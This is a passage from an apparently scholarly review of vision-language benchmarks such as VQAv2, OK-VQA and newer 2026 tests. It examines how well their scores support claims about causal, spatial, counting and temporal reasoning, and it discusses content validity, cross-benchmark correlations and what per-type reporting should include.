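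Li and colleagues report an overall gap of 14 points between GPT-5 and people, but they average the two scores differently. People's 72.3% is a plain mean of the seven reasoning types, while GPT-5's 58.7% weights each type by its number of questions. GPT-5's plain mean is 55.9%, which makes the gap 16 points.

The questions also favour people somewhat, because Li and colleagues dropped any question that three small models all answered correctly but had no similar filter for questions that people find easy. The human scores are based on about 600 answers, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±9 points for each question type. Neither problem is large enough to explain a gap of 55 points or more on spatial questions.

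### Models from 2026

The newest causal scores are much higher. For *CCRV-Bench*, Gao, Wu and Chang (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 800 questions about 100 photographs, using cause-and-effect relations that people had checked against the pictures. The questions ask what is holding something in place, what will happen next, why an object is in its present state, or what would happen if someone removed a support. Models answer in their own words. An answer gets a third of the marks each for the right objects, the right mechanism and the right conclusion, in that order, and a mistake at one stage loses the marks for all later stages.

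Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 89.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 89.3%. Gao and colleagues then repeated the questions under four constraints: replacing the objects' names with symbols, requiring the coordinates of the relevant object, adding a false statement about the picture, and limiting the length of the answer. Under these constraints, GPT-5.5's score fell by 10.4 points on average and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell by 29.7. Requiring coordinates lowered scores the most across the 14 models. Adding a false statement raised every model's score, perhaps because refuting it drew attention to the relevant part of the picture.

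The constrained scores depend on causal reasoning and on other skills, such as reporting a position in pixels, so a drop in them doesn't prove the causal reasoning was shallow. The unconstrained scores are fair evidence that leading models can now explain simple physical causes in a photograph. These scores don't cover motives, and no frontier model from 2026 appears to have a published score on VQA-Causal.

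Models have improved unevenly at spatial reasoning. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested models on IQ-style puzzles, some with drawn shapes and others with pictures of real objects. The two most spatial categories involve visualising solids and recognising rotated figures.

| Puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mean of 17 other models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
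| Solids, drawn | 44.8% | 23.8% | 35.2% | 28.1% | 85.0% |
| Solids, real objects | 55.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 36.7% | 96.7% |
| Rotation, drawn | 84.8% | 76.8% | 55.1% | 25.8% | 93.3% |
| Rotation, real objects | 35.1% | 74.2% | 80.4% | 35.2% | 98.3% |

Models used to score near chance on rotating drawn shapes. One now scores within ten points of people, but it did badly when the same kind of puzzle used real objects. All three models remain far below the human level at visualising solids. In *PolyComp* (2026), a test of reasoning about three-dimensional shapes built from cubes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.0%, Claude Fable 5 39.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.5%, where guessing gives 25%.

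OpenAI's o3 scored higher on rotation puzzles when it could crop and rotate the images and run code. With these tools, its score rose from 40.2% to 91.8% on puzzles with real objects, but only from 23.8% to 35.2% on puzzles with drawn solids.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tried to separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning. They had models describe puzzles about sequences, patterns and odd ones out before solving them, and checked the descriptions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still gave wrong answers to 9% and 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly, so some errors on multi-step questions come after the model has perceived the picture.

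Counting also remains a weakness. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected questions that students found easy and that chatbots had failed around October 2025. No model correctly answered more than 60% of the questions about counting objects in images. Across all the questions with an image, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 58.7%. These scores are low partly because the students looked for failures. Only about 43 of the 235 questions include an image and ask for a written answer. The results show that hard cases remain, but not how common they are.

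On this evidence, models are no longer weak at reasoning about simple positions, and they have nearly overcome their weakness with simple physical causes. They remain weak at three-dimensional reasoning and at counting in difficult pictures. Their reasoning about the order of events is harder to assess, because the most recent model with MMR-Life scores is GPT-5, from 2025.

There seem to be no comparable scores for 2026 models on negation and hypothetical questions. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) still relies on NegVQA's finding that 20 models did worse on negated questions, and the models it names, such as Qwen2-VL, are from 2024. The newest models in any of these studies date from summer 2026, so later ones may do better.

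### Do scarce training examples cause the weakness?

Weng and colleagues suspected that models fail at causal reasoning because their training captions rarely mention causes. They searched about 5.2 million captions from LAION-400M, a web collection, for words such as "because", "cause" and "lead to", and found them in 4,026 captions (0.08%). In COCO, 53 of 415,795 captions (0.01%) contained such words.

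Nobody checked these hits by hand, so the count has no measured precision, and the list lacks common wording such as "due to". The share of captions with a causal word is still surely small, but if the sample is typical, LAION-400M has about 310,000 such captions, many times more than Weng and colleagues later used to retrain a model.

Kamath and colleagues make the same argument for their four kinds of reasoning and point out that models do better where the training text has more examples. Their figures support this only in part. Molmo scored higher than LLaVA-1.5 on all four kinds. Its training text has more genuine counting and negation than LLaVA-1.5's, but only about half as much genuine spatial and temporal language.

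Part of Molmo's data marks object positions with coordinates, which a word search can't find, so the spatial count understates how much spatial data the model had to learn from. Model size also matters, as the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7% on the spatial test and the 7B version scored 37.6%.

Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP, that differed in model size, dataset size (80 million to 2 billion captions) and training length. As scale increased, errors fell steeply on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, but didn't fall at all on the spatial and temporal tests. Errors on negation fell very slightly from about 87%. Counting improved, but based on the fitted curve, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

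Adding web captions translated from other languages didn't help either. It lowered the smallest model's counting score from 43.4% to 23.3%.

Training this kind of model on more of the same captions, then, doesn't teach it these skills. This could be because people leave the information out wherever they write captions, but Kamath and colleagues mention another explanation. CLIP learns by matching each picture to its own caption among many others. If a caption mentions a dog, a ball and a beach, those words are usually enough to find the picture, so the model gains nothing by learning what "before" or "left of" means. If this explanation is right, extra examples would help little unless the training task also changed.

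Annotators can supply the missing language when asked. In the captioning experiment with 100 COCO photographs, the instructions used for PixMo, part of Molmo's data, asked for counts and positions. With these instructions, the number of captions with counting rose from 23 to 43 and the number with spatial language rose from 8 to 21, but only one caption had temporal reasoning. Length alone didn't help with the rarest kinds of reasoning. Of 50 captions with a 50-word minimum, 25 had counting, 10 had spatial language and none had negation or temporal reasoning.

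### Two fine-tuning experiments

Showing that scarcity causes the weakness requires changing the training data and holding everything else fixed. Kamath and colleagues did this for counting by further training two versions of LLaVA-1.5 (13B) on about 26,000 examples each. One version used the model's usual data, 6.9% of which involves counting. The other mixed in 9,000 questions from TallyQA, which raised the counting share to 39%.

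| Training | Counting share of added data | Score on the counting test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 49.8% |
| Usual data | 6.9% | 50.7% |
| Usual data and TallyQA | 39% | 54.4% |

The last two rows make a fair comparison because only the mix differs. The gain is 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 test pictures. If the two scores were independent, the margin on their difference would be about ±6 points, so the gain could be chance. The true margin may be narrower because both models answered the same pictures, but checking that would require the results for each picture. A score of 54.4% is also far below Molmo's 83.8%.

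In the causal experiment, Weng and colleagues trained NegCLIP to prefer true captions over reversed ones, using ten pairs they made from each of 4,891 "why" questions in VQA's training set. The resulting model, CausalCLIP, scored 61.5% on VQA-Causal, up from 50.9%, and 57.4%, up from 51.3%, on VCR-Causal, whose pictures and questions come from a different source.

| Phrases on VQA-Causal | NegCLIP | CausalCLIP |
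|---|---|---|
| Seven effect-first phrases | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Five cause-first phrases | 31.4% | 52.4% |

More than four-fifths of the gain on VQA-Causal came from the cause-first phrases, where CausalCLIP went from well below chance to about chance. Training mostly weakened NegCLIP's tendency to choose the caption that names the effect first. CausalCLIP's score is only three points above the 58.3% that a model would get by always choosing that caption.

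Two of the 12 phrases were absent from the training pairs. CausalCLIP improved from 67.0% to 72.2% on one of them, "is the consequence of", but fell from 69.8% to 56.5% on the other, "owe to". These results are weak evidence that it had learned about causes in general rather than about particular phrases. The training also slightly reduced the model's precision at finding the right COCO picture for a caption, from 41% to 38%.

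CausalCLIP can't settle the question of cause either, because its experiment changed two things at once. It added causal sentences, which were scarce, and reversed captions, which made the direction of causation matter for the training task. Training a version on the same true captions without the reversed ones would show how much of the gain came from the extra examples alone.

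## What scores on these benchmarks can support

Researchers still present VQAv2 as a test of reasoning. *MCD* (Li, Li et al., 2026), a paper on training small vision-language models to imitate larger ones, lists common-sense reasoning among the skills that VQAv2 covers. *DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2025) says the dataset targets visual understanding and common-sense reasoning, and that models are approaching human performance on it. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) calls VQAv2 a standard benchmark for fine-grained reasoning, but a paragraph later describes its typical questions as short and single-hop.

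### How the descriptions compare with the counts

The claim about common sense is partly right. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2015 survey, 18% or 47% of VQA questions needed common sense, depending on how many people had to agree. If "common-sense reasoning" means using everyday knowledge, VQAv2 contains plenty of it. The claim is misleading if the phrase also includes working out causes, the order of events or hypothetical outcomes, because causal questions make up about 1% of the dataset and nobody has counted the other two. Saying that VQAv2 "targets" common-sense reasoning is harder to defend than saying it "covers" it, because the question writers weren't asked to test any kind of reasoning.

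Models have now passed the human score, so the claim about human performance is out of date. People scored 83.30% on the first version of VQA. In the *MCD* experiments, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 92.75% on VQAv2 with four worked examples in its prompt, and the 2-billion-parameter version scored 84.62%. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and because the examples show a model what form the answers take, which matters a great deal under exact matching. The small model's VQAv2 score is also a poor guide to its performance on harder tasks. It scored 42.70% on MathVision, which consists of competition mathematics problems with diagrams, and 30.61% on MM-IQ, which consists of puzzles like those in IQ tests.

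Papers also overstate what some newer datasets test. *Decoupled Similarity for Task-Aware Token Pruning in Large Vision-Language Models* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) classifies MMBench, MME and POPE as multimodal reasoning benchmarks. But POPE only asks whether an object is in a picture, and Sterz and colleagues point out that most MMBench questions test perception.

### From a score to a claim

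Getting from a VQAv2 score to a statement about reasoning takes four steps:

1. **Answers to score.** A script compares the model's answers with the key and reports, say, 85%.
2. **Score to accuracy.** If workers wrote more questions under the same instructions, the model would probably score about 85% on those as well.
3. **Accuracy to ability.** Someone concludes that the model is good at visual reasoning.
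4. **Ability to use.** Someone else relies on the model to work out from photographs why a machine failed.

Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't establish an ability that the benchmark barely tests. The 85% accuracy on VQAv2 applies to questions like those in the dataset, and very few of those are about why something happened. A large test set doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate more precise for the same mix of questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure.

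Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they design tests for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. They use the term "content validity" for the match between a test's items and the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language-model benchmarks and defines it as whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing being measured. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes tests that cover the full scope of an ability from tests that cover only the part that is easy to measure. VQAv2's scoring favours the easy part, because one-word answers match the key far more often than explanations do.

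Content validity depends on the claim as well as the dataset. VQAv2 has good content validity for the claim that a model can count objects in photographs, because about a tenth of its questions begin with "How many". Its content validity is poor for the claim that a model can reason about what it sees, because most of the kinds of reasoning this suggests are rare in VQAv2 or have not been counted.

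The same check can reveal much larger gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Among the questions relevant to regulation, 61.6% were about a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% were about how reliably it performs. None were about evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, so high scores on all of those benchmarks would provide no evidence about these three capabilities.

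Few benchmark makers carry out such checks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half either used a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or did not define it. Slightly less than half came with neither an argument nor evidence that they measured it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), another review, reports that critics find this most troubling when a benchmark is presented as a measure of general ability.

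### Which claims each score supports

The table sorts common claims by the evidence they need. "Per-type results" means separate scores for each kind of question, along with the score of a blind baseline.

| Dataset | The overall score is enough | Per-type results are needed | No score on the dataset is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | The model gives the short answers people give to everyday questions about photographs | It can count, compare things, judge positions or explain causes | It can follow the order of events or work out what would happen if something changed |
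| OK-VQA | It can often name a thing in a picture and produce a fact about it | It can combine several facts to reach a conclusion | It can reason about the order or duration of events |
| LSMDC, missing word | It can predict which word a film describer used | It can recognise actions and objects in a short clip | It understands motives, causes or plot |

VQAv2's standard results already include a score for questions with number answers, which is a fair stand-in for a counting score. A causal score is also possible, since the validation set has almost 2,000 causal questions, but it would need a fairer way to score explanations than exact matching. For LSMDC, the essential comparison is with a similar model that reads the sentence without seeing the clip.

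The last column could change if someone labelled the questions and found enough of the missing types. Even a type that makes up 0.1% of VQAv2 would have more than 200 validation questions, but nobody can use them until they are labelled.

Scores on all three datasets can also show that one model matches the answer key more often than another. This is a narrower claim than "model A reasons better than model B", but it is enough for many research purposes.

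### The case for the older datasets

Much of the criticism applies to how people describe these datasets, not to the datasets. None of their makers set out to sample every kind of reasoning. Some descriptions are accurate. Vo, for example, presents OK-VQA as a test of outside knowledge, as its makers intended.

A fixed test also allows comparisons over many years, which reasoning benchmarks from 2025 cannot yet offer. The MCB model scored 59.71% on VQAv2 in 2017, the best model in a 2022 study scored 72.1%, and Qwen3.5 scored 92.75% in 2026. These scores come from different portions of the data and different training set-ups, and the questions have been public for years, so some models have trained on them. Even so, these differences cannot account for all of the 33-point gain.

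The strongest defence of these benchmarks is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. If a model that does well on VQAv2 also does well on causal questions, it matters less that VQAv2 has few of them. The *MCD* results allow a small test of this, with a large and a small model from each of three families. The six models rank in almost the same order on VQAv2 and MathVision, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The rank correlation between VQAv2 and MM-IQ is also 0.94, as is the one between VQAv2 and LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about pictures.

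The sizes of the gaps between models are much less consistent across benchmarks than the models' order. LLaVA-OneVision, with 72 billion parameters, scored one point below the smallest Qwen3.5 on VQAv2 (83.61% against 84.62%) but 15 points below it on the mathematics benchmark MathVision (27.32% against 42.70%).

### What correlations between benchmarks show

Benchmarks seem to agree mostly because some models are better than others at nearly everything. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports scores for 45 models on 13 tasks, and the average correlation between two tasks was 0.66. When the researchers controlled for each model's general ability, estimated from its average score on the remaining tasks, the average correlation fell to 0.09.

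The little correlation that remained was mostly between related tasks, averaging 0.38 for pairs from the same family of skills and 0.07 for pairs from different families. These tasks all involve documents, so the figures may differ for photographs. But they suggest that once a reader knows a model is generally strong, its score on one skill adds little information about its score on another.

Scores on different abilities also seem to be less correlated among strong models than among weak ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, compared the 50 best and 50 worst models on MMBench, which scores 20 abilities separately. Most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6 among the worst models, and the correlations were noticeably lower among the best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models improve at everything together, while strong models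 have learned the basics and differ on harder tasks. Part of the drop could also be statistical, because correlations shrink when the models have similar scores.

Benchmarks of the same subject can rank models differently. Zhang and colleagues compared 37 models on four visual mathematics benchmarks and found that the correlations between benchmarks were not particularly strong, with MathVista correlating least with the other three. A test of everyday photographs is therefore an unreliable guide to mathematical reasoning, and there is no reason to expect it to be a better guide to causal or temporal reasoning.

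Tests that share very little content can also correlate highly. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) reports rank correlations above 0.9 between some text-only benchmarks and DynaMath, a mathematics test that includes pictures, even though text-only benchmarks do not measure vision.

This weakens the common argument that a new benchmark is valid because its scores correlate with those on existing ones. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) introduces VisFactor, a set of 20 subtests of visual ability. The paper cites correlations of 0.81 with MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark, and 0.93 with VisualPuzzles as evidence that VisFactor measures what it should. Psychologists call this convergent validity, meaning that a test agrees with other tests of the same thing. But one subtest also correlates at 0.96 with a medical benchmark, which seems to reflect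 general ability more than a shared visual skill.

A benchmark therefore needs discriminant validity, a lack of agreement with tests of other things, as well as agreement with similar tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It also notes that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so a new one can only be compared with others that may be invalid.

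Correlations also ignore the level of the scores. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower on causal questions than on VQAv2, the correlation between the two would be 1, and every model would still be bad at causal questions. A VQAv2 score is a reasonable rough guide to which of two very different models is better overall, but it can't show what either model is unable to do.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

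A more direct way to check whether a VQAv2 score reflects a general skill is to test the model on questions from other datasets. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, tested two models of the time, ViLBERT and ALBEF, this way. They trained each model further on one of four datasets (VQAv2, GQA, Visual Genome or VizWiz) and tested it on all four.

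Accuracy fell whenever a model was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. The smallest drop was 5.3 points, for a model trained on VQAv2 and tested on Visual Genome. The largest drops were on VizWiz, whose questions come from blind users. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned to solve particular benchmarks rather than to answer questions about pictures.

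Part of the drop occurred because some versions of the models could only choose from a list of common training answers. With the list from VQAv2, a perfect model could score at most 43.6% on VizWiz but up to 96.7% on GQA. The lists don't explain the whole drop, because all the models that used them scored at least 21.5 points below the maximum their list allowed on other datasets.

Agrawal and colleagues then read through the failures. On GQA questions with the answer "no", ViLBERT scored 24 points lower after training on VQAv2 than after training on GQA. Many of the questions it missed combined several conditions, such as "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?" This would be expected if VQAv2 has few compositional questions.

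Other failures came from wording. VQAv2 usually asks about chairs with "What is ... sitting on?", whereas GQA uses "What kind of furniture is ...?" When the VQAv2-trained model was tested on GQA, its accuracy on questions with the answer "chair" fell from 48% to 38%. The drop between datasets therefore reflects both missing reasoning and unfamiliar phrasing, and the study doesn't measure how much each contributes.

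Exact matching understated accuracy. When people judged the answers instead, accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points, and the increase was usually larger when the training and test datasets differed. This narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets but didn't close it.

Models trained on VQAv2 lost the least accuracy when tested on the other three datasets in the study. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that VQAv2 is the most varied of the four. Current vision-language models learn from many datasets at once, so the sizes of these drops no longer apply to them.

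### Who still reports these scores

VQAv2 remains standard in research on making models more efficient. A vision-language model turns an image into hundreds or thousands of small units called visual tokens, and pruning methods save computation by discarding the less useful ones. Ma and colleagues tested their pruning method on eight benchmarks, including VQAv2, GQA and VizWiz. *FlashVLM* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 14 image and video datasets, also including VQAv2 and GQA.

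Pruning papers use these benchmarks partly for convenience. Cai and colleagues copied the scores of all the competing methods from an earlier paper, which they could do only because the papers used the same tests. Pruning papers also make a modest claim, since they need to show only that a model does about as well after pruning as before.

An average across benchmarks can hide losses on some of them. Ma and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 kept 100.3% of its original performance with two-thirds of its visual tokens removed. They divided each new score by the old one and averaged the results over eight benchmarks. The score on VizWiz rose from 50.0% to 54.5%, and without VizWiz the average is 99.1%. On VQAv2 and GQA, the pruned model did slightly worse than the original.

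Coverage also matters here because pruning may damage some skills more than others. When the model kept only 64 of its 576 tokens, its VQAv2 score fell from 78.5% to 76.7%. That drop could come from a small loss across all questions, or from a loss of about 15 points on questions with number answers and none elsewhere. The difference matters to anyone who needs the model to count.

VQAv2 is also common in research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues chose VQAv2 and VizWiz for *MCD* because other researchers in that field use them, and added five newer tests.

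Researchers evaluating general-purpose models have turned to other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues consider VQAv2, GQA and VizWiz too simple for current models, partly because the answers are often one word. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of how such tests have changed, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) place MMBench, SEED-Bench and MMMU at the current frontier. OpenAI reported a score of 84.2% for GPT-5 on MMMU. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj argue that models quickly reach high scores on each generation of tests, and that these scores then hide weaknesses. This applies to the newer tests as much as to VQAv2.

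### Whether the newer tests publish their counts

The MMR-Life paper compares its benchmark with nine other multimodal reasoning benchmarks and lists how many types of reasoning each one distinguishes. Six of the nine distinguish one to six types. The other three, MMMU, MEGA-Bench and MMIU, have no entry. They are also the three largest, with between 8,000 and 11,600 questions each. They may sort their questions in other ways, such as by subject, but a subject label doesn't show whether a question needs causal or spatial reasoning.

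MMR-Life reports the number of questions for each type, from 255 spatial questions (9.6%) to 568 analogical ones (21.5%), so readers can calculate the margins of error that its table leaves out. For GPT-5, these are between 3 and 6 points across the seven types. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.1% on the causal questions and GPT-5 scored 41.1%, although GPT-5 was 13 points ahead overall. With 263 causal questions, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show which model is better at causal reasoning.

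DARE, a multiple-choice test by Sterz and colleagues, has five categories: counting objects that meet a condition, spatial order, common sense about people, culture, and "trick" questions based on mistakes models had made. The test portion has 223 to 258 questions per category, which gives each category's score a margin of error of about ±6 points. The categories cover people's motives and likely next actions, but not physical causes or hypothetical changes.

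A benchmark can rank models much as other benchmarks do on average and still have coverage gaps. *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki and Ozawa, 2025) ranked 27 models on 26 benchmarks and compared each benchmark's ranking with the average. MMStar's ranking was among the closest to the average. MMStar sorts its questions into six abilities: two kinds of perception, reasoning about individual objects, logic, science and technology, and mathematics. None of these is specifically about time, causes or hypothetical situations.

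Suzuki and Ozawa also trained a simple classifier to tell which of 16 multiple-choice benchmarks a question came from, given the picture and the question. It was right 79% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Each benchmark evidently has its own kind of content, and they concluded that no single one covers everything.

A varied 1% sample of the questions from all the benchmarks ranked models almost exactly as the full set did, with a correlation above 0.96. A test this short is efficient for ranking models, but it makes rare question types harder to score. One per cent of the 93,996 questions is about 940, and if 1% of those were causal, the test would include only about nine causal questions.

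### What a sound report would contain

A paper that uses VQAv2, OK-VQA or LSMDC as evidence of reasoning should give four things besides the overall score:

- the number of questions of each reasoning type, with the definitions and an estimate of how many labels are wrong
- the score for each type, with a 95% range
- the score of the same model without the picture or clip, also for each type
- the human score under the same scoring rule

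VQAv2's questions don't change, so one group could label the validation questions by type once and publish the labels for everyone else to reuse. The set is large enough to give useful scores for each type, with margins of error of about ±1 point for spatial and compositional questions and ±2 points for causal ones. OK-VQA's test set is probably too small for a separate causal score, so a report should give only the number of causal questions.

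Suppose a model scores 85% on VQAv2 overall, but 19% on the causal questions with the picture and 11% without it. The 19% is close to the human level under this scoring rule, since people scored only 21.5% on "why" questions in the first version of VQA. The picture added 8 points, with a margin of about ±2, and the model could get more than half of its causal score from the question alone. A reader could conclude that the model uses the picture for some causal questions, but that the answer key is too strict to show how well it explains causes.
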